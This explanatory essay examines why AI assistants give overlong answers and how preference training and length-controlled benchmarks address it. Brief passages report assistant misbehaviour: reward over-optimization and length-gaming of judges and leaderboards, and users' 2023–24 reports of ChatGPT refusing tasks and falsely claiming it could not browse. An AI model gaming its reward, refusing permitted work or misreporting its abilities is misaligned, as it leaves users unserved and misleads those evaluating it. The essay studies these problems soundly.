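# Why users complain that AI assistants are wordy, and what the complaints say about preference training

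## What is a padded answer, and how do assistants learn to answer?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google) respond to what people type. Each runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text piece by piece. Users often complain that the answers are too long, restate the question, repeat warnings, and take several paragraphs to reach the main point. Developers have responded by retuning the models and adding settings for shorter answers.

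The complaint is a little odd, because developers train these assistants partly to write answers that people prefer. They show paid judges two answers to the same question, record which one the judges prefer, and adjust the model to write more like it. One possible explanation for the complaint is that the answers people choose as paid judges differ from the ones they want when they use an assistant.

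### Needed length, over-explanation, padding and hedging

"Too long" can mean several different things, and they call for different cuts.

Some questions need a long answer. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, asks for longer answers on complicated topics and step-by-step advice, and for shorter ones in casual chat or when a simple question has a factual answer. If a user asks for the capital of France, the assistant should reply that it is Paris. A paragraph about French history and cuisine that names Paris only in its last sentence violates the spec. So does replying only "about 100" when a user asks how many piano tuners work in Chicago, because that number is an estimate and the user can't judge it without the assumptions behind it.

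Over-explanation is text that is true and relevant but goes beyond what the person needed, such as background nobody asked for or a second solution after one that works. *When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026) compares model answers with accepted human answers to questions about hardware description languages, the code in which engineers specify chips. It flags 65.7 percent of the model answers as redundant, against 4.4 percent of the human ones. Even with the extra text, 49.0 percent of the model answers left out something the accepted answer covered. But the model answers were more readable in 58.3 percent of questions, against 35.1 percent for the human answers. Presumably some of the redundant answers were also the more readable ones, so a judge who values readability and a judge who values brevity would prefer different answers to the same question.

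Padding is text that could be cut from an answer without loss to the person who asked. The usual forms are preambles, restatements and closing offers. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) sorted the text of 500 model answers, mostly to factual questions, by what it did. About 42 percent of the text was the minimal answer, roughly a third was extra information or explanation, and the remaining quarter was pleasantries, repetition and irrelevant text. The irrelevant text came to about 18 percent, but that figure is a poor guide to current assistants because much of it came from small models that kept generating text after answering. In about 19 percent of the answers, the minimal answer did not come first, usually because pleasantries did. This is what users complain about when they say assistants bury the point, and it is partly separate from length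 because a long answer can still put the point first.

Whether extra explanation counts as padding depends on the reader. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes how chatbots asked for a one-line technical command often wrap it in several lines of formatting, restate the request and explain what the command does. An experienced programmer could cut all of that, while a beginner might want the explanation. When two researchers on the Poddar team marked the same 50 answers, they disagreed most about which text was redundant.

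Hedging is wording that weakens a claim ("probably", "it depends"), and a caveat is a warning or qualification added to an answer. Whether either is useful depends little on its length. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that the assistant should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. In the same document, OpenAI ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right one, but a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one.

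*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes an example of needless hedging by InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner to ChatGPT. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that nobody can accurately predict this. It then went through the size, weight and density of the cannonball and the material of the pumpkin, and mentioned the pumpkin's obliteration only in its closing words.

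Assistants can also hedge too little. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work by Ulmer and colleagues which found that models give decisive, helpful-sounding answers at the expense of expressing uncertainty. This finding and the finding that assistants hedge too much can both be true if the hedges are in the wrong places. In that case, a developer who removes hedges to save words will remove some that users need.

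### Two answers about a bike ride

Most of this shows up in a pair of answers that OpenAI has published. In August 2026 it replaced ChatGPT's everyday model, GPT-5.5 Instant, with GPT-5.6 Sol, and its announcement, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), shows an answer from each model to the same question. The user asks whether they can cycle from the Mission, a district of San Francisco, to Ocean Beach after work "without getting soaked". GPT-5.5 Instant's answer is 177 words long and Sol's is 70.

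| Model | Content | Words | What it does for the rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | Probably yes; expect to stay dry | 20 | Answers the question, with a hedge |
| | Announcement of a list | 5 | Nothing (padding) |
| | No meaningful rain in the forecast | 8 | Gives the reason |
| | Headwind near the beach, gusts of 20–25 mph | 20 | Warns of a harder ride |
| | Wind will slow the rider rather than wet them | 11 | Explains the obvious |
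| | Temperature will drop by a few degrees | 29 | Background to the jacket advice |
| | Mist may leave a cotton shirt clammy | 47 | A caveat, three sentences long, that leaves the answer as it was |
| | Bring a light windbreaker | 9 | Gives the rider something to do |
| | Official warning about surf and rip currents | 28 | A caveat for a rider who stays at the beach |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, you should stay dry | 5 | Answers the question |
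| | No rain expected after work | 8 | Gives the reason |
| | Headwind of 10–20 mph, perhaps stronger gusts | 21 | Warns of a harder ride |
| | No rain shell, but bring a wind layer | 16 | Gives the rider something to do |
| | Offer to watch the forecast and send an alert | 20 | A closing offer, padding for most riders |

Another reader might mark some of these rows differently, but by this marking the two models use about the same number of words on what the rider needs (the answer, the reason, the wind and the jacket), with 57 for GPT-5.5 Instant and 50 for Sol. Nearly all of the difference in length is in the remaining text, which is 120 words for GPT-5.5 Instant and 20 for Sol. Both answers open with the verdict, but the advice to bring a windbreaker comes after 140 words in the older model's answer and after 34 in Sol's.

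The user then adds that they will leave around 5:30. This doesn't change the answer, which is that the rider will stay dry and should bring a light jacket. GPT-5.5 Instant's 166-word reply goes through rain, temperature, wind and fog again, then restates the forecast for each leg of the ride. Sol's reply is 50 words, and most of it is also repetition.

Sol's version also has faults. The closing offer takes up 20 of the 70 words in its first answer, a larger share than any single item in the longer one. The answer also omits the surf warning, which is a good cut only if the user means to ride to the beach and straight back rather than swim, and the question doesn't make that clear. The word count also makes Sol look slightly more concise than it is, since a weather widget appears with its answer and may show some of the forecast that GPT-5.5 Instant put into sentences.

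OpenAI chose this example to advertise the newer model, and OpenAI itself judged Sol's answer the stronger one. A single pair of answers cannot show how often either model pads. The question is also easy to answer briefly. The right length is harder to choose for medical questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card (a report on safety and performance tests) for the August models, says that a longer answer may be better when the extra information is valuable, but that unnecessary length makes an answer less useful to patients and clinicians.

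### From comparisons to an assistant

OpenAI has not explained in detail how it trained either of these models. For the first ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) said in its November launch post that it used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. Ouyang and colleagues describe those methods at length.

The researchers began with GPT-3, a language model that continued text but was not specifically trained to answer people. About 40 contractors wrote model answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then worked as raters, people paid to judge answers. For each prompt, a rater ranked between four and nine answers. Each pair of answers in a ranking gave one preference label, a record of which answer the rater preferred, so ranking four answers gave six labels and ranking nine gave 36.

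Developers ask for comparisons because people score answers inconsistently, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. It is easier to choose the better of two answers than to give one answer a 6 and mean the same by it next week. But a comparison label contains very little information. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) defines it as the prompt, the two answers, and a marker for the winner, without the rater's reason.

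The labels go into a reward model, a second model that developers train to give any answer a single score. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) traces to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model scores a long answer 2 and a short one 1. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that a rater will pick the long answer about 73 percent of the time. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, and equal scores give 50 percent.

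Training adjusts the scores to fit the labels. The penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the answer the rater picked. In the example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the rater picked the long answer and 1.31 if the rater picked the short one, so an unexpected label moves the scores more than an expected one. The formula can also be used to work out the score gap from the labels. If raters pick the long answer 60 times in 100, the gap that fits best is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The formula doesn't include length, so length affects the scores only if longer answers won more often, because it then helps to predict the winner.

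The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from the version that imitated the contractors. No rater looks at the answers during this stage. The 40 raters in 100 who wanted the short answer only make the gap between the two answers' scores slightly smaller, and training pushes towards the higher score every time, so a small length bias can grow. Some newer methods skip the reward model but still train the assistant on the same labels.

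In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote that the model was "often excessively verbose" and gave two causes, both arising from this process. The first was that "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". The second was over-optimization, which means raising the score past the point where higher scores go with better answers. OpenAI was well placed to judge its own product, but the post includes no measurements of either cause that would let readers check the diagnosis.

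For the final evaluation of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues gave raters written instructions that counted "not giving overly long or rambling answers" as part of being helpful. But a rater is badly placed to judge which text is rambling. As Ouyang and colleagues point out, the raters did not write the prompts, could misread what the user intended, and could not see the setting in which anyone would read the answer. A rater comparing the two cycling answers can see that one of them covers mist, temperature and surf but, unlike the user, is not trying to get out for a ride.

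The claim to test is that a label records which answer won a comparison, while the user may want something else. OpenAI's two causes of wordiness have different implications for this claim. If raters prefer longer answers than users do, the labels misrepresent what users want. If over-optimization is the cause, the assistant could be wordy even if raters and users want the same thing. It is also possible that users disagree about length and only those who wanted less text complain. The claim gains support if people choose the longer answer when they compare two, but are better served by the shorter one when they need an answer for something.

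## Who complains about long answers, and how common is the complaint?

Complaints about wordy assistants are easy to find, but it is hard to measure how common they are. This matters because if only a small and unusual group wants shorter answers, preference labels could still describe most users' preferences fairly well. A developer who shortened every answer to please that group would then make the answers worse for everyone else.

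### What people say in forums and in the press

Many people who complain have a problem to fix and want only the fix. In an undated thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Verbose responses need a /v switch not default as it is*, one user wants ChatGPT to answer briefly by default, with a switch for anyone who wants more. The user objects that ChatGPT tries to cover every possible answer, and is tired of typing "briefly" all the time. Others in the thread suggest custom instructions, which ChatGPT applies to every conversation. One of them shows the effect by asking how many teeth a hippopotamus has. The usual answer takes three sentences, gives 36 to 40 teeth and explains what the teeth are for. With instructions to be brief, the answer is one sentence but gives a different number, 40 to 44. The thread has only a handful of participants, and no post has more than two likes.

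Jesus Diaz, a columnist, makes the same complaint more forcefully in Fast Company's *Why AI chatbots are so unbearably chatty*. He asked ChatGPT why chatbots talk so much and judged three quarters of its 671-word answer to be empty. He objects to needless explanations, obvious caveats and detours. When ChatGPT finally gave him a one-word answer, it added a long apology and promised not to do it again. Diaz reports that friends and strangers share his irritation. He also admits that he keeps using these assistants because they save him time on research, so usage figures would not reveal his complaint.

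More recent complaints come from Reddit. The AI Downside's *'It Answers in Poetry Now'* (2026), a post on a blog that collects grievances about AI, quotes users of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT from one week in August. One user of a Gemini forum estimated that at least half of a typical response was "poetry" and that one point in six was relevant. Another user had spent the week telling Claude to rewrite its summaries in simpler language.

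But much of what these users describe is a problem other than length. Some object to jargon, and one had to look up words that Claude used. Others object to unrequested opinions or invented numbers. Cutting such an answer in half wouldn't fix most of these faults.

Evidence like this shows that the complaint exists and what people mean by it. It is almost no help in judging how common the complaint is, because the quotes in The AI Downside were chosen to fit a theme. The blog's editor had planned to cover two days of posts but extended this to a week because two days yielded too few. The post also mentions users who were happy with their assistant, and a thread containing the argument that the models might be getting more capable even as their prose got worse.

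### Studies that count

For *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) paid people to look back through a month of their ChatGPT conversations and submit answers that had disappointed them. After discarding unreliable entries, the researchers had 377 answers from 94 people. GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date, wrote all of them. Participants assigned each answer to one or more of seven categories of dissatisfaction, which the researchers had drawn from 59 earlier papers.

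"Overly detailed or too long" was one item within one of the seven categories, response format and attitude, which also covered tone, structure and excessive agreement with the user. Participants picked that category for 106 of the 377 answers, or 28 percent. This is a rough upper limit on complaints about length, and the true share is presumably well below it. The limit is rough because a person who asked for three sentences and got ten might instead have picked the most common category, that ChatGPT had misunderstood what they wanted.

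Kim and colleagues relied on people's memories. Researchers can avoid this by searching logged conversations for users who react to an answer in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, did this for 109 conversations from two public collections. WildChat has logs from people who used a GPT service for everyday tasks and got free access in exchange for sharing their conversations. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare models. In long conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback on the previous answer, and praise was rare.

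Their scheme sorts negative feedback into four types: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and saying how to correct it, and asking for missing information. A complaint that an answer was too short fits the last type, but a message such as "shorter, please" goes into one of the general types and is not counted separately. The study doesn't report what share of complaints are about length. *WildFeedback* (2024), which also classifies dissatisfaction in logged chats, traces much of it to factual errors and has a category for insufficient detail. It would probably classify a complaint that an answer was too long as a matter of style.

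Another weakness of logs is that someone has to label the feedback in them. Liu and colleagues did this by hand, but a larger study would need a model to do it. When they tried GPT-4o-mini on the same conversations, it found only about 36 percent of the messages that contained feedback.

Gan, Held and Yang (2026) counted complaints about voice assistants more directly. For *Putting HUMANS first*, they had 776 people in the United States each talk to one of seven models for up to ten minutes, then rate the conversation and explain the rating. Of the 741 who left comments, 621 expressed some dissatisfaction or suggested an improvement. The researchers had GPT-5.2 draw up 25 categories from those comments and assign each comment to one or more. One category was overly verbose responses.

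| Study | What the percentages are shares of | Closest category to "too long" | Closest category to "too little" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 522 category picks for 377 ChatGPT answers | Format and attitude, 20.3% | Too general, unoriginal or lacking information, 20.5% |
| *WildFeedback* | Signs of dissatisfaction in logged chats | Style, 7.0% | Insufficient detail, 5.5% |
| Gan and colleagues | 621 critical comments on voice conversations | Overly verbose, 17.2% | Incomplete answers, 6.3% |

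Length is a minor category of complaint in these studies. Even in the voice study, which counts verbosity separately, it ranked fifth, behind a robotic way of speaking (42.8 percent), failed tasks, slow responses and stilted conversation. None of the studies gives a separate figure for hedging or repeated caveats.

The 17.2 percent is also a share of only the dissatisfied participants. Of everyone who left a comment, 107 people, or about one in seven, complained that the assistant said too much. Several features of the study probably push that number up. The rating form included an instruction to be critical and a question about whether the conversation was appropriately concise, and that question would remind some people of a fault they might not have raised themselves. Participants also listened to the replies, so they couldn't skip ahead. One commented that they stopped paying attention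 because replies to simple questions had so much detail, even though the information was generally useful.

Other features make the complaint look less common. One participant said that the assistant was very cautious and kept repeating itself. This is close to a typical complaint about hedging and padding, but Gan and colleagues give it as an example of stilted conversation. Another participant wanted "a little side chatter", which most of the Reddit complainers would call padding.

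Verbosity may matter less to people than its place in the list suggests. The rating that covered conciseness, which Gan and colleagues called naturalness, had the weakest correlation with overall satisfaction (0.63, compared with 0.77 for answer quality and 0.78 for task success). A user can find an assistant long-winded and still be fairly satisfied with it, as Diaz seems to be.

One in seven is a lot of people for a product with hundreds of millions of users. But that figure alone doesn't show that preference labels misrepresent what users want, because none of these studies also had people choose between a long answer and a short one.

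### Complaints that answers are too short

People also complain when assistants write too little. In the winter of 2023–24, many users decided that ChatGPT had become "lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT 'should now be much less lazy!'*, Fortune). OpenAI acknowledged the complaints in December, but said it had not updated the model since 11 November and any change was unintentional. One developer, Rob Lynch, reported that ChatGPT wrote shorter answers in his tests when it was told the month was December rather than May. In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an update meant to fix the problem.

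"Lazy" covered several faults, though. Users also complained that ChatGPT refused tasks or falsely claimed it couldn't browse the internet. Nagpaul's examples of the model ignoring instructions include people who asked for a short summary and got an essay. One Reddit user asked for three or four sentences at most and got a paragraph of ten. So users complained about both laziness and long answers in the same few months, and some of those who were angry about laziness were angry about long answers.

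When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users complained that its answers were short and cold by comparison. Length and warmth changed together, so it is hard to tell from the complaints which of the two people missed.

*‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026), published on the blog The AI Downside two days after its post about wordy assistants, quotes someone who had used Perplexity, an AI search engine, for three years and found that its answers had become much shorter. It also reports that Claude had turned terse, in the same month that other users called Claude unbearably wordy. The post says that it is not a survey and that forums attract annoyed people. It groups the shorter answers with tighter usage limits and withdrawn models as signs that a subscription now buys less. Some paying users therefore see a short answer as cost-cutting, whatever it contains.

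Many complaints that answers are too long or too short are about change. The Perplexity user compared new answers with the ones they were used to, and so did the Claude users who said its writing had declined. It is therefore risky to infer a preferred length from a burst of complaints, because making default answers longer or shorter will annoy somebody who was used to the old ones. Assistants' reputations also change. Diaz found Claude's answers shorter than ChatGPT's, and a software founder he interviewed thought Claude and Perplexity were both better at avoiding filler. By August 2026, Claude was a main target of complaints about wordiness, and Perplexity of complaints about brevity.

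It is unclear from these counts whether users complain more often about too much or too little. In the ChatGPT study, participants picked "too general or lacking information" almost exactly as often as all the format and attitude problems combined. Length was only part of that second category, so complaints about too little probably outnumbered complaints about too much. In the voice study, verbosity was nearly three times as common as incompleteness.

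### Are the complainers typical?

Those two results may differ partly because users can skim an answer that is too long but have to ask again when it is too short. The second request is logged, so counts based on follow-up messages probably miss more of the overlong answers than of the short ones. Skimming is harder in voice conversations, where complaints that answers are too long are more common than complaints that they are too short.

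Users often say nothing when an answer disappoints them. Kim and colleagues found that participants did nothing further about roughly a third of the answers that had disappointed them, and some ended the conversation. A developer who looked only at follow-up messages would miss this dissatisfaction. Forums, by contrast, overrepresent complaints, because hardly anyone starts a thread to say that an answer was the right length.

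People who object to length might also know more than the average user. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate their understanding of how language models work, then compared those who rated themselves high with those who rated themselves low. Format and attitude made up 24.8 percent of the high group's picks and 15.1 percent of the low group's. The low group more often picked answers that were too general or lacked information (27.0 percent, compared with 17.7 percent for the high group). This fits the idea that experts want shorter answers than novices do.

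The first half of that result looks fragile. Some participants submitted many more answers than others, so Kim and colleagues also calculated the shares for each person and averaged them, which gives everyone equal weight. On average, high-knowledge users complained about format or attitude in 28 percent of the answers that disappointed them, compared with 25 percent for low-knowledge users. Most of the gap disappears, so it probably came from a few people who complained often. The gap in complaints about thin answers holds up somewhat better, at 30 percent for high-knowledge users and 38 percent for low-knowledge users. Knowledge here means knowledge of language models, so an experienced programmer who has no idea how ChatGPT works would count as a low-knowledge user.

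The task also matters. *When LLMs Over-Answer* found that excess text in model answers about chip-design code was worst when the person wanted code written and comparatively mild for conceptual questions. These are judgements of text, not complaints from users, but they suggest that two people with identical tastes could form quite different opinions of an assistant if one uses it to write code and the other to explain ideas.

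Some evidence suggests that the complaint doesn't come only from people who would complain about anything. Gan and colleagues assigned models to participants at random, so fussy participants should have been spread fairly evenly across the seven models. Complaints about verbosity still varied by model, appearing in 27.1 percent of the critical comments on Qwen3-Omni and 23.3 percent of those on Voxtral, both openly available, compared with 17.2 percent overall. Each model had only about 110 conversations, so each of those two percentages represents fewer than 30 people.

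## How can unneeded length be measured?

The number of complaints doesn't show how much of an answer is surplus. Word counts don't either, because some questions need long answers. One method is to use only questions with an obvious shortest answer and count whatever goes beyond it. The more common method uses ordinary questions and corrects the scores for length afterwards.

### Counting characters beyond a minimal answer

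YapBench, a benchmark from January 2026, uses questions with an obvious shortest answer. As *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes it, the benchmark has 304 English prompts of three types:

- 60 give the model almost nothing to work with, such as "help", "42" or a row of dots. The right reply is a few words, usually asking what the person wants.
- 126 ask for one fact, such as who wrote *1984*.
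- 118 ask for a single line of code or a single command, such as one that counts the lines in a file.

For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer they considered correct, clear and sufficient. If that minimal answer has B characters and the model's answer has L, the model's score on the prompt is

max(0, L − B)

so lower is better. The minimal answer to the question about *1984* is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. "George Orwell wrote 1984." has 25, so it scores 12. The researchers take a model's median score for each type of prompt, then average the three medians. Medians keep a few enormous answers from dominating the result.

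The published table has 76 entries, and some models appear twice because the researchers tested them with and without a reasoning mode. The averages run from 22.7 surplus characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1,427 for GLM-4.5, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI. GLM-4.5's average is uncertain by nearly 500 characters either way, but it would rank last even at the low end of that range. Among models that were new at the time, GPT-5.2 averaged 86.8, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 97 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 226. Newer models had a slight tendency to be wordier (the correlation with release date was 0.21).

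GPT-3.5 Turbo came first, but a version of GPT-3.5 also wrote the answers that disappointed people in the study by Kim and colleagues, often because they were thin or generic. So a model can pad very little on easy questions and still leave many people dissatisfied.

The surplus also varies widely by type of prompt, which the average doesn't show. GPT-5 had the lowest surplus of any model on factual questions, at 8.5 characters, but 272.5 on the nearly empty prompts. GPT-4o had a surplus of 57.5 characters on the nearly empty prompts and 395.5 on one-line coding tasks. People who use GPT-4o for shell commands and people who use it for trivia could reasonably disagree about whether it is too wordy.

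YapBench assumes that one minimal answer to each prompt suits everybody. The researchers settled these answers by internal review, and rewrote or dropped prompts when they kept disagreeing about what was sufficient. This makes the scores easier to defend, but it also removes cases that users would disagree about. Some of the remaining prompts are still open to disagreement. When asked for the world's largest desert, Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica, explained that scientists define deserts by how little rain or snow they get, and listed the three largest. Many people expect the answer to be the Sahara, and some of them would think "Antarctica" alone was a mistake. YapBench counts both the explanation and the list as surplus.

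The researchers also didn't check whether answers were correct, because they thought the questions were too easy to get wrong. But the extra text can be wrong. Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury as the smallest planet, then added that Pluto is larger than Mercury, even though the diameters in its reply show the opposite. YapBench penalizes that sentence only for its length. And because scores can't go below zero, a model that returned nothing would get a perfect score.

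The researchers also queried the models without a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation. Consumer apps have these instructions, so the scores may not match the default answers people complain about.

### Predicting who would win at equal length

Most questions people ask have no agreed minimal answer. For these, researchers usually have a judge compare two answers, and then they estimate how much length affected the verdict.

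AlpacaEval was a popular test of this kind in 2023 and 2024. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer the same 805 instructions. A judge, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, reads each pair of answers and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. The judge favoured long answers, so a developer could raise a model's win rate by making it wordier.

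Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tried to estimate what the win rate would be if the two models' answers were equally long. They began by fitting a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(tested model wins) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function is the curve that turns score gaps into probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model. The model term is a single number for how much better or worse the tested model is than the baseline. The instruction term allows for the fact that some instructions suit the baseline better than others. The length term is

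φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference)

where the regression estimates φ separately for each model. The tanh function levels off. It is 0.76 when the tested model's answer is longer by one standard deviation and 0.96 when it is longer by two, so making a long answer still longer adds little.

After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, recalculated the probability of winning for each instruction, and averaged the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on a typical instruction the model term is −0.4, the length term is 0.6 and the instruction term is zero. The sum, 0.2, gives a 55 percent chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the chance falls to 40 percent. On this estimate, the model won more than half its comparisons only because it wrote more.

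They tested the correction by telling models either to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, or to answer with as much detail as possible. A good correction should make these instructions matter less.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise to detailed | Raw gap | Corrected win rate, concise to detailed | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 to 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 to 51.6 | 9.7 |
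| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 to 23.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 to 23.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 to 33.8 | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 to 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 to 12.8 | 5.4 | 15.8 to 22.0 | 6.2 |

GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 percent, depending only on whether the researchers asked it to be brief or wordy. After correction for length, the range was 41.9 to 51.6 percent. People usually quote this result, which, along with Mixtral's, makes the correction look most effective. For Claude 2.1, the win-rate gap between concise and detailed answers shrank only from 15.2 points to 12.1, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grew from 5.4 to 6.2. Corrected win rates are higher for these models, so the gaps are smaller in relative terms. Dubois and colleagues measured the improvement this way, as a fall in relative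 spread from 25 percent to 10.

The remaining gap is hard to interpret. The correction may miss some of the judge's length bias, or the models may have left out something useful when told to be concise, in which case the concise answers really were worse. GPT-4 Turbo's results seem to fit the second explanation slightly better. Its standard answers score 50 percent by definition, and after correction its concise answers scored 8.1 points lower, while its more detailed answers scored only 1.6 points higher. But the data show only that shorter answers lost, which would happen under either explanation.

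Dubois and colleagues exposed the same difficulty by trying to cheat their own method. They cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7 percent, suitably low for a model that mostly outputs fragments. The corrected rate was 25.9 percent, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness and then removed the effect of shortness. They then added a penalty on large length effects, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first. This lowered the corrected rate to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the raw rate.

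The main evidence offered for the correction is that it brought AlpacaEval's rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, where people judge the answers. The correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07), and agreement with Arena is an imperfect test because Arena's voters also favour longer answers.

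### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the one they prefer. The site ranks models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the votes. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group behind it, added style to the calculation. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) explains the change and opens with the question of why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Claude so low.

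The ordinary Bradley–Terry regression predicts each vote from the gap between two models' scores. Style control adds four more terms to the sum, for the differences between the two answers in length, lists, headers and bold text. Each difference is relative to the total:

(A's amount − B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount)

An answer of 520 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) counts as barely longer than one of 500, while an answer of 40 counts as much longer than one of 20. The regression estimates the model scores and the style coefficients together, so a model's new score is an estimate of how well it would do against answers in the same style.

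Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. LMSYS normalised the features before fitting, so if one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, a fairly typical advantage in length would raise a model's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50 to 56 percent. This effect is modest in any one vote but matters more in a ranking, where a wordy model has the advantage in most of its contests and the scores near the top are close together.

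When LMSYS controlled for formatting but not length, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, more than three times as high as when it controlled for both. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so without length in the regression, the list coefficient included much of the effect of length.

Some of the changes in overall rank were large:

| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
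|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the rankings, and the Claude models rose. This fits the suspicion that the small models had been winning partly on presentation. Length explains only part of these shifts. GPT-4o mini dropped two places when LMSYS controlled for length and five when it controlled for formatting, and formatting also made more difference than length to Claude 3 Opus. LMSYS counted Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, although its overall rank did not change and it gained only one place on hard prompts.

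The method assumes that once the regression has accounted for which models are competing, any remaining link between length and winning comes from style. LMSYS gave a good reason to doubt this. On a reasoning question, an answer that works through the steps is likely to be both longer and better. A regression on past votes would attribute some of that answer's success to its length and remove that credit from the model's score. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials to separate the effect of length from that of quality. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the method to emoji and emotional tone, but Arena still described the analysis as observational and warned that other factors might explain the results.

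Arena has kept style control. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* for August 2025 explains that the ranking for models with web search would default to ordinary Bradley–Terry scores because style seemed to affect votes differently there. This implies that style control was the default for ordinary chat. Arena was apparently still publishing a style-controlled text ranking in 2026, because andreferretti's *Text style control is out of sync*, posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, asks for a missing Gemini model to be added to it. In May 2026 Arena added terms for two more biases it had found in votes from one type of session. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns of the conversation.

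The exception for web search suggests that the effect of length on votes depends on what the voter is trying to do. If voters liked length for its own sake, it should have roughly the same effect everywhere. Arena gives no figures for the difference, though, and other aspects of style could account for it.

### A charge per character on health answers

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well a model answers health questions. A grader checks each answer against a list of criteria and awards points for the ones it meets. Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so a model can raise its score by covering everything that might be on the list.

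OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the system card for the models it released that month, therefore reports scores adjusted for length. To estimate how much length was worth, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and fitted a straight line to the scores. An answer of 2,000 characters, perhaps 300 words, gets no adjustment. On the main HealthBench test, each further 500 characters costs 2.99 points out of 100, and each 500 characters below 2,000 earns the same amount:

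adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (length − 2,000)/500

The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol had a raw score of 52.1, and its answers averaged 1,514 characters. That is 486 characters under the neutral length, so the adjustment adds 2.99 × 486/500, or 2.9 points, for an adjusted score of 55.0.

The charge varies between tests. It is 3.92 points per 500 characters on HealthBench Hard and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians. On HealthBench Consensus, where every recent model scores about 95, it is only 0.20. These are the results for the August models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, and for the model they replaced:

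| Test | Model | Raw score | Average length | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | GPT-5.5 Instant | 50.9 | 1,922 | 51.4 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.1 | 1,514 | 55.0 |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.7 | 1,567 | 53.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | GPT-5.5 Instant | 21.3 | 1,794 | 22.9 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.1 | 1,450 | 31.4 |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.9 | 1,523 | 28.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | GPT-5.5 Instant | 40.7 | 2,775 | 38.4 |
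| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.6 | 2,894 | 54.0 |
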